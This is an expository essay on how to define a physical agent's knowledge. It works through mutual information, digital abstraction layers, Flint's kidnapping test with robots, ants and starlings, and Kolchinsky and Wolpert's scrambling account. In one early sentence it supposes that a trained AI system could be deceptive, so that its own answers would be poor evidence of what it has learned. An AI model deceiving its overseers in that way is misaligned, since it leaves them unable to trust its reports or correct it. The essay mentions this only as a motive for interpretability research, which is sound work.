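# Defining a physical agent's knowledge by how its performance depends on its environment

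## The question, and why correlation with the environment is not enough

Philosophers have mostly studied knowledge as something a person has. They start with a person's belief and ask what else must be true for it to count as knowledge; the best-known answer is "justified true belief". But people are also physical objects, as are dogs, robot vacuum cleaners and computers with cameras. Each has internal physical states, in synapses or memory cells, that have come to vary with its surroundings. A physical account of knowledge has to specify which of these states amount to knowing something about the surroundings, without assuming a believer at the start. One family of proposals does this by considering how much less successful the agent would have been if its surroundings had been different.

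In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint asks how you would test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. He also gives more abstract versions, in which the system is a position in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours) or just a list of numbers that changes over time. Nobody tells you where the agent ends, what code it uses or which events are computations. Flint's series of posts that followed, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), asks what the claim could mean at the level of physics.

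Flint wanted conditions for the accumulation of knowledge that are both necessary and sufficient, so that anything able to steer the future towards a goal must count as accumulating knowledge. The conditions should apply to any region of space, whatever its internal structure, and use words like "agent" or "computer" only after defining them physically. An account that begins with believers and their beliefs doesn't meet these requirements, because the person looking into the container does not yet know whether anything in it believes anything. Flint was motivated by AI safety and wanted to tell from a trained system's internals whether it had learned more than its makers expected, since a deceptive system's own answers would be poor evidence.

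He contrasts three processes that all settle into a small set of outcomes despite disturbances: a ball rolling down a hill, a computer calculating the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate, and a team of people building a house. He thinks only the house-building involves accumulating knowledge. A good definition of knowledge should distinguish it from the other two.

### Agents, environments and bits

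The *agent* is the part of the world to which someone ascribes knowledge, though *system* is a better word for something like a rock, which does little. The *environment* is the rest of the world that the agent may know about. The agent's *internal state* is its physical configuration at a given moment, including any memory. Its *performance* is a number that measures how well it does a stated task over a stated time, such as the share of the dust that a robot vacuum picks up in an hour. When chance affects performance, *expected performance* is the average.

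The remaining notion is *mutual information*, which measures how far two things correlate. It comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, and the formula is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before observing X, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

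Suppose Y is a lamp that is on half of the time, and X is one memory cell in a robot, whose job is to hold a 1 when the lamp is on and a 0 when it is off. Before anyone reads the cell, the uncertainty about the lamp is exactly 1 bit. Now let the cell match the lamp nine times in ten. Once you have read it, the lamp still has two possible states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the uncertainty left over is

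0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

So the cell and the lamp share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A cell that always matched the lamp would share 1 bit with it, and a cell set by a coin toss would share none.

A cell that is wrong nine times in ten also shares 0.531 bits, because reversing its reading would make it right nine times in ten. Mutual information doesn't measure whether the cell is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) lists this among the ways the measure differs from what biologists usually mean by information. In their sense, a vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about an approaching snake and can be false, while the snake carries no information about the call. Mutual information is symmetric and has no truth conditions, and almost any physical system has a great deal of it.

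The measure is defined over a probability distribution of many cases, so a single snapshot of the container does not determine it. To find its value, you would have to set up the container many times with the contents arranged differently, let it run each time, and tabulate the resulting state of the region of interest against that of everything else. Someone has to choose which arrangements to include and how often to include each one.

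### Looking like the territory

Flint tried three definitions that treat knowledge as a correspondence between a map and its territory. In the simplest, knowledge accumulates in a region when that region increasingly resembles the larger system around it. For example, as a ship's crew survey a coast, the ink on their chart takes on the shape of the shoreline. You could confirm this by laying the chart beside an aerial photograph and checking that dark patches on one tend to fall where dark patches fall on the other. The same check would work for figurines on a table in a military planning room, once you had plotted their positions against those of the towns and regiments.

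It stops working as soon as the crew scan their chart. The file holds everything that was on the paper, but the charges in the computer's memory cells are not arranged in the shape of the coast. Where each bit goes depends on the file format and on which disk space was free. If the software compresses the file, neighbouring stretches of coast may not even have separate bits. Flint concludes that a map can take a form nobody could recognise by examining the system at one moment.

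Resemblance can't distinguish the scanned chart from random bits even if we let a program decode the bits into a picture first, because a program with no restrictions can turn any string of bits into any picture. The scanned chart differs from random bits in that a different coast would have produced different bits. We can see this only by comparing many cases, as mutual information does.

### The rock

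Flint's next definition is therefore that knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system increases. This definition works well even when we don't know how the region encodes information. For example, suppose a computer with a camera in the container is programmed to find a certain object and store its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's physical state will correlate with the object's position. Someone measuring the mutual information will detect this correlation even if they don't know that the thing is a computer.

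But light from the object also falls on the computer's case and every other surface in view. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over many runs, the microscopic state of the case will also correlate with the object's position, so by this definition the case would know where the object is. Flint's own example is a rock in orbit, which accumulates enormous mutual information with human affairs as light from the Earth alters its surface.

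The physics of light gives this a good deal of support. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, Riedel and Zurek (2010) calculated how much scattered light reveals about which of two places a tiny sphere occupies, which is one bit, as with the lamp. They found that the number of separate batches of photons that would each supply nearly the whole bit grows in proportion to the time the light has been shining. For a grain of dust a thousandth of a millimetre across, one microsecond of sunlight makes about 100 million copies. Light arriving perfectly evenly from all directions makes no copies, because the photons' directions are already as random as they can be and scattering cannot leave a record in them. Riedel and Zurek regard that case as very unnatural. The physics paper *Redundant Records of the Past* (2026) treats the existence of this redundancy as beyond question and traces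 it to two mechanisms working together.

These copies are in the light, though, and the rock has to retain them. It also gives off heat, which carries away part of any imprint, and Flint doesn't estimate how much remains. Moreover, an imprint in one atom carries information about the Earth only to the extent that you can account for everything else that has struck that atom. If an unknown, perfectly random influence flips the atom's state half of the time, its mutual information with the Earth is zero. Because light makes so many copies, such noise in single atoms should not wipe out the correlation with the surface as a whole, just as many unreliable witnesses can together establish a fact. "Enormous" may be too strong for a real rock, but the counterexample requires only that the rock's correlations go far beyond anything we would call its knowledge, and this seems safe. Kolchinsky and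 Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, observe that correlation generally builds up whenever physical systems come into contact.

Mutual information also fails to measure self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something about itself. But the mutual information between any object and itself equals the object's entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), whether or not the object has examined itself, so even a rock would count as having complete knowledge of itself.

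### Digital layers and the camera

The problem with the rock seems to be that nothing could ever access the information in it. The imprint is scattered over countless electrons, and the rock's behaviour as a rock doesn't depend on it. By contrast, what a computer does next depends on which bits in its memory are 1 and which are 0, and hardly at all on exactly where the electrons sit within a memory cell.

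Flint calls this arrangement a *digital abstraction layer*. It is a way of sorting a system's microscopic configurations into groups so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. Most ways of sorting fail this test. Suppose a toy system has four microscopic states and moves from 1 to 3, from 3 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 back to 1. If we sort the states into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the system alternates between the groups, because both states in each group lead to the other group. If we sort them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, knowing that the system is in {1, 3} is not enough to predict its next group, because it stays in that group from state 1 but leaves it from state 3.

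Real systems can have such layers too. In a memory cell, a vast number of electron arrangements fall into two groups, "high" and "low". In DNA, the many possible positions of a handful of atoms fall into four groups, the bases A, C, G and T, so each base holds two bits. People have also built patterns in the Game of Life whose large blocks of cells behave like single cells of a bigger Game of Life. You can predict the next state of these large cells from their current state alone. But if you recorded only whether each row of the small grid had an odd or even number of live cells, you could not predict the next record from the current one.

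Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of levels like these in *Software in the natural world*. Their starting example is a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. To test for such independence in any process, they group its microscopic histories by the forecast each gives for the coarse level, then group the coarse level's own histories in the same way. If the two groupings match, the microscopic detail adds nothing to the forecast, and the coarse level behaves like software. The theory applies to probabilistic systems and brains as well as designed machines, so the idea of a digital layer does not assume a computer.

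Flint's last correspondence definition says that knowledge accumulates where a digital abstraction layer exists and the mutual information between the layer's high-level configurations and the system's low-level configurations increases. This definition includes the genome, the computer with the camera and the brain (assuming that synapses work somewhat like memory cells), but excludes the rock's scattered imprints.

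Taken literally, the wording is too broad. A memory's physical state determines its bits, so if the "low-level configurations" include the machine itself, the mutual information always equals the uncertainty of the bits. A computer that filled its disk with the results of coin tosses would then count as rapidly accumulating knowledge. Counting only low-level configurations *outside* the machine fixes this, but again excludes self-knowledge.

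Flint's own counterexample still applies to the repaired definition. In it, a computer merely records everything its camera captures. The computer's bits form a perfectly good digital layer, and they correlate with the surroundings in far more detail than the memory of a person who watched the same scenes, forgot most of what she saw and came away understanding how the place works. The definition therefore credits the computer with more knowledge than the person.

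A better recording format will not help, because computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. This is the *data processing inequality*: for any function t, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose the robot in the lamp example stores three independent readings of the lamp, each right nine times in ten. Together they share about 0.862 bits with the lamp. The robot then takes a majority vote, keeps the verdict and erases the readings. The verdict is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and it is what the robot would use to decide whether to switch the lamp off, but it shares only about 0.816 bits with the lamp. By the definition, the robot has lost knowledge. If it had kept the readings as well, its knowledge would have stayed the same. Building a model from stored observations therefore never counts as a gain in knowledge.

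The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had made a closely related point about perception. For Dretske, information existed objectively in the world before there were minds, and gauges and magnetic disks carry it just as people do. Recognition requires discarding some of it. To recognise a letter A, a computer has to ignore that particular A's size, colour and tilt, and a machine that could only pass along what it received would recognise nothing. Similarly, you can glance round a room and see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. If Dretske is right, knowing consists partly in discarding information, which counts as a loss when knowledge is measured by mutual information.

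### Fixing the level of description

In a comment on Flint's post, the user duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, as long as one specifies the level at which the object is described. On this view, the counterexamples are unfamiliar cases of knowledge. The rock does know about human affairs when described as a quantum object, because someone who examined it for long enough could read them off. When it is described as an ordinary lump, it knows roughly which chemicals went into it and where its largest fractures are, but nothing about human affairs.

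Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master answered that it can't be absent altogether, though knowledge of a particular fact can be. This answer is consistent and may be enough for some purposes. But it gives up the distinction between the presence and absence of knowledge, which the challenge was about, because anyone who points at a region of the container and says it contains knowledge will almost always be right.

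Flint agreed that the rock contains the information but said he was after something else, which he called "action-readiness". He would not be very worried if his robot vacuum had recorded some videos of people, but he might switch it off if it had worked out a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. The videos could contain all the data that such an understanding requires, so counting bits at a fixed level of description will not distinguish the two vacuums.

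The discussion then turned to what makes information ready for action. duck_master suggested that the representation has to be simple enough for an agent to act on easily. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of what it saw (scrambled digests that nobody can feasibly reverse) would have knowledge it could not use. Flint agreed about the emphasis but doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are a much simpler representation than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics stored as a PDF, but the textbook is the one that lets you do new things.

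Computer scientists have made parts of this precise, beginning before Flint wrote. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, and for anybody else they are close to worthless. So the theory brings in V, the set of prediction methods that a given observer is able to use, and defines

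I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V achieves in predicting Y, either without X or with it. When V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a realistic V the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting the messages takes the usable information from nearly zero to something substantial, although no new evidence has come in. That is the verdict one wants about the camera.

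Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further in the same direction. They divide the information in data into structure that a limited observer can learn and a part that will always look random to that observer. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at games using only the rules and its own play. Classical measures imply that it gained almost no information, because the rules and the learning method both have short descriptions. Their measure of structure, by contrast, can rise through computation alone. They add that it does not show whether the structure will matter for any specific task.

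Both theories require somebody to choose the observer, which leaves a gap for Flint's purposes. The recorder in the container holds a lot of usable information if V is the set of methods available to a code-breaking agency, but it may hold none if V is whatever the recorder's own circuits can do. A physical definition would have to determine V from the machinery inside the region, and then connect prediction to what the machinery does next. Another commenter, Chris Leong, doubted for a related reason that a definition of knowledge independent of goals would work well. Flint accepted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts for any intelligent finder to decode. The question is a fair one, and neither a goal nor a choice of V answers it by itself.

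### Necessary, probably, but not sufficient

In one sense, some correlation with the environment still looks necessary for knowledge. Suppose an agent's internal state is statistically independent of some feature of the environment, and the agent can't observe that feature later. Then, averaged over the possible environments, it can do no better than the best single plan chosen in ignorance of the feature. A robot whose memory cell has zero bits of mutual information with a lamp may leave the lamp in the right state by luck, but not consistently. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also conclude that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for what they call semantic information, the kind that means something to the system itself. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they define semantic information as a portion of the correlation, so it could hardly exist without any.

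Correlation is necessary only for knowledge of facts that vary across the cases under consideration. The product of 384,384 and 20,201 is 7,764,941,184 in every possible environment, so H(Y) is zero and nothing can share any bits with it. But someone who has just done the multiplication knows something she did not know before. A theory of knowledge of one's environment does not cover this sort of arithmetic, or anything about the environment that the chosen distribution holds constant.

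Correlation with the environment is not sufficient for knowledge. Suppose two robots each have a memory cell that matches the lamp nine times in ten. In one robot the cell controls the arm that works the switch, but in the other a wire has come loose and the cell controls nothing. Both cells share 0.531 bits of mutual information with the lamp, because mutual information depends only on the joint probabilities of cell and lamp, which are the same in both robots. The disconnected cell may still hold knowledge of a sort, as a chart does even if nobody reads it. But only the connected cell can affect its robot's performance, and mutual information does not measure that difference.

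## Moving an agent to another environment and measuring what it loses

Only the robot whose memory cell controls the switch can do worse when its cell is wrong about the lamp, even though the other robot's cell is equally accurate. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, bases his fourth attempt at a definition on differences of this kind. He starts from the informal standard he used to judge his first three definitions, that knowledge is whatever brings about effective action towards a goal. He then asks what this means for a physical system, and his answer depends on how well the system would have done in a different world.

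To make that exact, we need the agent's *performance profile*, which is its expected performance in each possible environment, with its present internal state held fixed. It can be drawn as a graph with the possible environments along the bottom and the expected score as the height. Goodwin's *Formalizing Properties of Agents* (1993) described something similar long before Flint. Its framework covers systems as different as thermostats and robots, and gives the agent a score for every possible starting state of the world. The agent's expected success is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each state is. Goodwin counted only behaviour that an observer can see, so "go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" would count as a task, but "go outside and find out whether it is raining" would not, since an agent could come back wet without having formed any belief about rain.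 Flint added the step of redrawing the graph as the agent's memory changes.

### The satellite tracker and the search engine

Flint imagines a computer that scans the sky for a satellite so that it can send the satellite some information. Its radio observations are noisy, and it combines them into an estimate of the satellite's position. It has enough power to transmit only once.

Suppose there are ten equally likely positions, and the tracker's final guess is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Before the first observation, the profile is flat at 0.9, because the tracker has that chance of reaching the satellite wherever it is. Just before transmission, the tracker's memory holds a single guess, say position 7. With that memory, it will succeed only if the satellite is there, so the profile is 1 at position 7 and 0 everywhere else. The profile's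 average over the ten positions has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1.

So gathering evidence has made the tracker more dependent on the state of the world. Flint calls this the counter-intuitive thing about knowledge, which we usually think makes an agent more flexible. He compares it to placing bets. An agent that has to take one irreversible action must first commit to some state of the world, and if it has gathered its evidence well, the spike will be over the actual state. For our tracker this happens nine times in ten.

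The loss is harder to see in Flint's second example. Someone who grew up in a community that bans technology arrives in the modern world and struggles to find food, housing and health care, until a stranger shows them how to use a search engine. They now do better in many circumstances, but worse than before in any world where search engines exist and give false answers. Flint points out that there are far more physical arrangements in which the answers are false than in which they are true. He concludes that knowledge seems necessarily to bring some loss of robustness.

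"Necessarily" is probably too strong. The newcomer could check each answer against a second source and would then lose little in the misleading worlds. Learning something that holds in every environment under consideration, such as the product of two numbers, can also raise the whole profile without creating a peak. The tracker's peak comes more from having a single transmission than from the evidence. One transmission can reach only one position, so once the tracker has settled on its aim, the ten heights in its profile must add up to 1, whatever it has learned.

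### Three go-karts

Flint makes the idea more precise with the example of a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming turn and plans its steering to match. Just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world, replace the turn with a left one, and unfreeze it. The computer needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it has partly committed to going right. The kart therefore takes the left turn badly, and worse than if it had approached that turn normally.

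Another kart, with a simpler computer, drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. Swapping the turn makes no difference to this kart, since it would have driven straight into the wall of the left turn anyway. As Flint says, this doesn't make it a better kart, because right turns do not change into left turns on real courses. Only the planning kart has built up any knowledge of the turn ahead.

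This comparison leads him to the *kidnapping test*, which suddenly moves an agent from one environment to another and compares how well it does there with how well it would have done if it had been there from the start. The test is repeated for many environments similar to the original one. The agent has accumulated knowledge of its environment to the extent that moving it makes its performance systematically worse.

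The test also handles the camera, which was a counterexample to Flint's definition by digital layers. He imagines a third kart that bumps its way round the course while a hard drive records all its sensor data. This kart has even more mutual information with the course than the planning kart. But it doesn't use the recordings to steer, so it drives into the left turn as it would have without them, and the move doesn't worsen its performance. This result agrees with Flint's intuition that the planning kart knows more, though he is less willing to say that an accurate chart contains no knowledge if its ship sinks before anyone uses it.

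### The loss as a formula

Let U(x, e) be the expected performance, from the moment of the move onwards, of an agent with internal state x in environment e. Fixing x and letting e vary gives a performance profile. The *kidnapping loss* lets x vary as well:

L = E[U(x(e), e)] − E[U(x(e′), e)]

Here x(e) is the agent's internal state at the moment of the move if it has been in e until then, e′ is a different environment picked at random, and E is the average over environments and chance. Both terms score the agent in the same environment over the same period, and they differ only in where its internal state was formed.

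Suppose the lamp robots' task is to make sure the lamp ends up off. The connected robot presses the switch when its cell holds a 1, so it succeeds nine times in ten. If we move it, just before it acts, to a room where the lamp is in the opposite state, it succeeds one time in ten, so its loss is 0.8. The robot with the loose wire never presses the switch. It succeeds half the time with or without the move, so its loss is zero. The formula also distinguishes a cell that is right nine times in ten from one that is wrong nine times in ten, which mutual information cannot do. A connected robot with the wrong cell would do better after the move, so its loss would be −0.8.

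The tracker succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the satellite stays where it was. If, just before transmission, we move the tracker to a world where the satellite is in a randomly chosen different position, it succeeds only if its guess was wrong in the original world and happens to match the new position. The probability of this is 0.1 × 1/9, or about 1.1 per cent, so the move reduces the tracker's probability of success by about 0.89.

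A machine that always aims at position 3 has a profile that is a spike exactly as sharp as the tracker's, but its loss is zero. Its internal state is the same wherever it has been, so over the ten positions it succeeds one time in ten whether or not we move it. If we move it from an environment where the satellite is at position 3 to one where the satellite is elsewhere, it goes from success to failure. This doesn't count as a loss, because the test compares the machine with a copy that had been in the new environment from the start, and that copy would fail too.

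A peaked profile and a kidnapping loss give two different definitions of knowledge, and Flint's writing contains both. Before he refines the idea with the go-karts, he suggests defining knowledge as the extent to which anticipated performance is sensitive to the environment. By that definition, the position-3 machine would know as much as the tracker. The closing post of his series describes the account as an increasing sensitivity of *actions* to the environment. This is closer to the kidnapping test, because the position-3 machine takes the same action everywhere. The kidnapping loss is the better definition, since a machine that never responds to anything shouldn't count as knowing where the satellite is.

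The table sets these cases beside the mutual information between each machine's state and the satellite's position.

| Machine at the moment of the move | Success if there from the start | Success if moved | Loss | Bits shared with the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker before its first observation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracker about to transmit | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.889 | 2.54 |
| Tracker with a guess, and time for a complete new scan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.54 |
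| Machine that always aims at position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The result for the position-3 machine holds for every agent that Goodwin calls *reflexive*. A reflexive agent responds only to the immediate stimulus, so a single internal state is enough to produce all its behaviour. This means x(e) and x(e′) are the same state, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the loss is zero for every task and every set of environments. The kart that bumps into walls is nearly reflexive.

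The result also depends on what counts as "the start". In Goodwin's framework, an agent's initial state contains any explicit knowledge its designer gave it. Suppose an engineer had looked up the satellite's position and so built the machine to aim at position 3. If the machine's history begins when someone switches it on, its loss is still zero. If its history begins with the engineer, the loss is 1, the largest possible, because the engineer would have built it to aim at position 5 had the satellite been there. Flint's wording doesn't specify which history to use. The longer one seems right if we want to credit the machine with what the engineer found out, and the shorter one if we want to know what the machine has learned for itself.

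### Time to learn again

The test measures how much an agent depends on its stored information before it can replace that information. A tracker that already has a good guess but still has time for a complete new scan loses nothing by the move, even though its memory is as well correlated with the satellite as that of a tracker about to transmit. If the chance of finishing a new scan in time is r, and a finished scan replaces the old guess, the loss is (1 − r) × 0.889, or about 0.44 when r is one half.

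For practical reasons, roboticists study how a robot recovers after being moved. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the *kidnapped robot problem* as one in which a robot has been tracking its position when someone suddenly carries it to an unknown location. The robot's sensors do not register the move, so it has to recover from a badly mistaken belief about where it is.

In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) compared how well two programs could find a small wheeled robot's position after it was moved. Both programs started with the correct position. The researchers then picked the robot up and put it down in ten different places in each of three settings. Their own program works out the possible positions afresh from sixteen distance readings at every step. In a small laboratory,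 it settled on a position in under a second every time. The standard program settled in seven cases out of ten and took 59 seconds on average, even though the researchers had made it start a new search. In an apartment, their program took 12.3 seconds on average and never failed, while the standard one failed eight times out of ten. On a whole office floor, the standard program never settled.

Suppose the robot in the laboratory had a ten-minute job that it could do only while it knew its position. It would lose less than 0.2 per cent of that time if it recovered in under a second, and about 10 per cent if it took 59 seconds. The kidnapping loss would then be at least fifty times greater for the slow program than for the fast one. If the loss measures knowledge, the fast program seems to have known almost nothing, even though both programs had accurate information about the robot's position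 when the researchers picked it up.

Flint partly anticipated this. He says the test would still work on a more sophisticated kart, built for courses that change shape, as long as the kart acted on a model that took time to build up. This is right if we score only the first moments after the move. But a short scoring period misses knowledge the agent uses later, such as a robot's memory of where its charger is, which matters only when the battery runs low. A longer period would cover the robot's use of that memory, but would also give it time to find the charger again.

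It seems better to plot the loss against the time since the move than to report a single number. The two programs in the laboratory would then have similar losses in the first instant and very different ones ten seconds later, and we could describe the difference as one of learning speed. Covering the agent's sensors after the move to prevent relearning works for the tracker, which needs only its stored guess to transmit, but not for the planning kart, which can't drive far without its camera and would soon crash on a familiar turn as well.

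A much older experiment with birds shows how much the measured loss can depend on when it is measured. Between 1948 and 1957, the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught nearly 15,000 migrating starlings on the Dutch coast, flew them to Switzerland and released them there. Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, reanalysed the records of ringed birds that people later found. The adults found in autumn had continued roughly south-west, as if they were still in the Netherlands. Those found in winter had gone north-west, towards the region where they had presumably spent the winter before. Each group had only twelve birds, but the directions within each were consistent. Someone measuring the adults' performance would have found a large loss in October and a much smaller one by January.

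The juveniles kept flying roughly south-west and ended up in southern France and northern Spain, well away from their population's usual winter quarters. They did much worse at reaching those quarters than young birds released in the Netherlands, but Flint's test compares a moved agent with one that has been in the new place from the start. Pot and colleagues found no sign that the juveniles copied local starlings, and think they mainly followed an inherited direction, though learning may play a part. If the direction is wholly inherited, a chick of the same parentage raised in Switzerland would have flown the same way and missed the winter quarters too, so the juveniles' kidnapping loss would be about zero, as it is for the position-3 machine.

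### Which environments, and at what moment

The loss also depends on when the tracker is moved. It is zero before the tracker's first observation, because the tracker's memory does not yet depend on where the satellite is. It then rises as evidence comes in and the time left for correction shrinks, reaching 0.889 just before transmission and dropping to zero after it. The tracker may still have the satellite's position in memory, but none of its later actions depend on it.

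Researchers who study ant navigation choose carefully when to move an ant, because the result depends on what the ant is keeping track of at that moment. Many ants keep a running record of their distance and direction from the nest, which biologists call *path integration*. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes an experiment in which researchers caught some ants at a feeder and others just before they entered the nest, then released both groups in the same unfamiliar area. The ants from the feeder still had the whole journey home on record, but the record of the ants caught at the nest was almost back to zero. An experimenter who moved only the second group could easily conclude that these ants don't keep track of where they are.

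In *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, Bollig, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Tunisian desert ants to visit a feeder 10 metres from their nest, then carried them about 100 metres away. When released with a crumb of food, the ants ran 10 metres in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder, then began searching for the nest. Their error showed that they had stored the distance and direction from feeder to nest. If we had known only their kidnapping loss, whether 0.9 or 0.5, we could have concluded only that they had been relying on something.

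Some stored information shows only if the new environment contains the right cue. Bollig and colleagues also let ants feed for a day in a zone where they frequently fought with a neighbouring colony. The next day, after the ants had run the length of their homeward journey in a remote field, the researchers put ten of them in a small arena with four ants from that colony and kept ten others alone. The ants that had met enemies then searched further in the direction that leads from the conflict zone to the nest, while the ants kept alone did not. Both groups had the same training and presumably much the same memory of the zone, but it influenced the search only after an encounter with enemies, so a test in a field without enemies would have missed it.

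Flint asks for environments "similar to the original", but the measured loss depends on how similar they are. Suppose the tracker's beam is wide enough to reach the positions on either side of its aim. Then shifting the satellite by one place does no harm to a tracker that had found it, but shifting it to the opposite side of the sky does. Including very different environments can also lower the average loss. If half of the environments in our test have no satellite, the tracker fails in them whatever its history, and the average loss falls from 0.89 to about 0.42 (assuming that a tracker which has found nothing aims at random), although the tracker has not changed.

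The dependence is useful because the choice of environments determines what the knowledge is about. Moving the tracker to worlds that differ only in the satellite's position tests its knowledge of the position, and using worlds that differ only in the satellite's radio frequency tests its knowledge of the frequency. But an agent's total knowledge then has no meaning without a list of possible environments and a probability for each. Mutual information also requires such a list, so the kidnapping test is no improvement on it in this respect.

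A smaller choice is how to pick the destination. The formula requires it to differ from the agent's original place. If we instead let the tracker return to its original position one time in ten, its success after the move rises from 1.1 per cent to exactly 10 per cent, the same as blind guessing, and its loss becomes 0.8. This has the same effect as removing the correlation between the tracker and the satellite without changing anything else about either.

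### When the moved agent does better

The loss can be negative. Suppose a fault makes the tracker always aim exactly one position to the left of the satellite. It always fails if left alone but succeeds one time in nine if we move it to a random different position, so its loss is about −0.11. A negative loss seems right here, because the tracker's information is systematically misleading and it does better without it. An engineer who found out about the fault could still recover the satellite's position from the tracker's memory, because the memory and the position share the full 3.32 bits of information.

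A negative loss can also have a cause other than misleading information. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained simple learning programs on 60 variations of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. They trained some programs with random disturbances and others without, then tested both groups with the disturbances. The programs trained with disturbances did better in some cases, but in several others those trained without them scored higher, in averages over 500 programs. The same thing happened when the ghosts in PacMan could teleport in the test but not in training. The researchers compare this to practising tennis indoors, where a player can learn the basic strokes without wind.

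The programs trained in the disturbed games had still learned something about those games, but learning there was hard, and the programs trained in the calm games had gained better general skills. Bono and colleagues found that familiarity with the test environment tended to help when the two groups had explored different situations during training. When they had explored mostly the same situations, the programs from the calm games did as well or better.

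Comparing in both directions removes part of this confusion. Suppose tennis players who trained indoors score 60 indoors and 50 outdoors, while players who trained outdoors score 45 indoors and 42 outdoors. The loss from playing indoors without having trained there is 60 − 45 = 15. The corresponding loss outdoors is 42 − 50 = −8, because the players who trained indoors do better there than those who trained outdoors. The average loss is 3.5, a small overall advantage for playing where you trained. If indoor training raised a player's score by the same amount everywhere, that amount would be added in the indoor comparison and subtracted in the outdoor one, so it would cancel out. The effect of a court on which everybody scores badly would also cancel out. The cancellation is exact only when these effects add to one another and each environment is used equally often for training and testing.

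Ecologists meet the same problem when they move plants between sites to test whether each population does best at home. In *Extensive variation, but not local adaptation in an Australian alpine daisy*, local plants did worse wherever the difference was significant. The result can also depend on the comparison. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* describes an experiment with six species. When the researchers compared local with foreign plants in each garden, only one species showed a clear local advantage. When they pooled all the data and compared plants at home with plants away from home, they found a home advantage across the six species together. An agent's kidnapping loss could likewise differ between one pair of environments and an average over many. Even a clear, positive loss may come from a body that suits one place better than another rather than from knowledge,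 as it can in plants.

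## Scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings

The kidnapping test moves a whole agent and needs somebody to supply a task. In their 2018 theory, Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead imagine *scrambling*, an intervention that destroys some or all of the correlation between a system and its environment but leaves each otherwise unchanged. Instead of setting a task, they ask how well the system keeps itself in existence afterwards. They call mutual information and similar measures *syntactic information* because these don't reflect what a correlation means to anyone. *Semantic information* is the part of the syntactic information that the system needs to stay as viable as it was.

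### Viability before and after

The theory starts by dividing the world into a system X and an environment Y. At time 0 there is a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of finding the system in state x and the environment in state y together. The two then interact, perhaps with some randomness, until a later time τ. A *viability function* V gives a number for how well the system has kept itself in existence by then. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

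V = −H(X_τ)

H is the same measure of uncertainty as before, so viability is highest when the system's final state is least uncertain. They give two reasons for this choice. First, a system is alive in only a tiny fraction of its possible arrangements. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46,000,000. If the system's final state could be almost anything, it is almost certainly outside the living set, wherever that set lies. Second, physics connects entropy with heat and work, which makes it possible to compare the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it.

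Full scrambling replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). Each system state is as common as before, and so is each environment state, but knowing one no longer helps to predict the other. The same physical laws then run from both starting points, and the difference in the result is the *viability value of information*:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

Scrambling the correlations is like taking a large collection of systems, each in its own surroundings, and shuffling which system goes with which surroundings. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, they will crumble no faster than they would have in their original fields, so the information in a rock has almost no value to it. We couldn't draw this conclusion about Flint's rock in orbit from mutual information.

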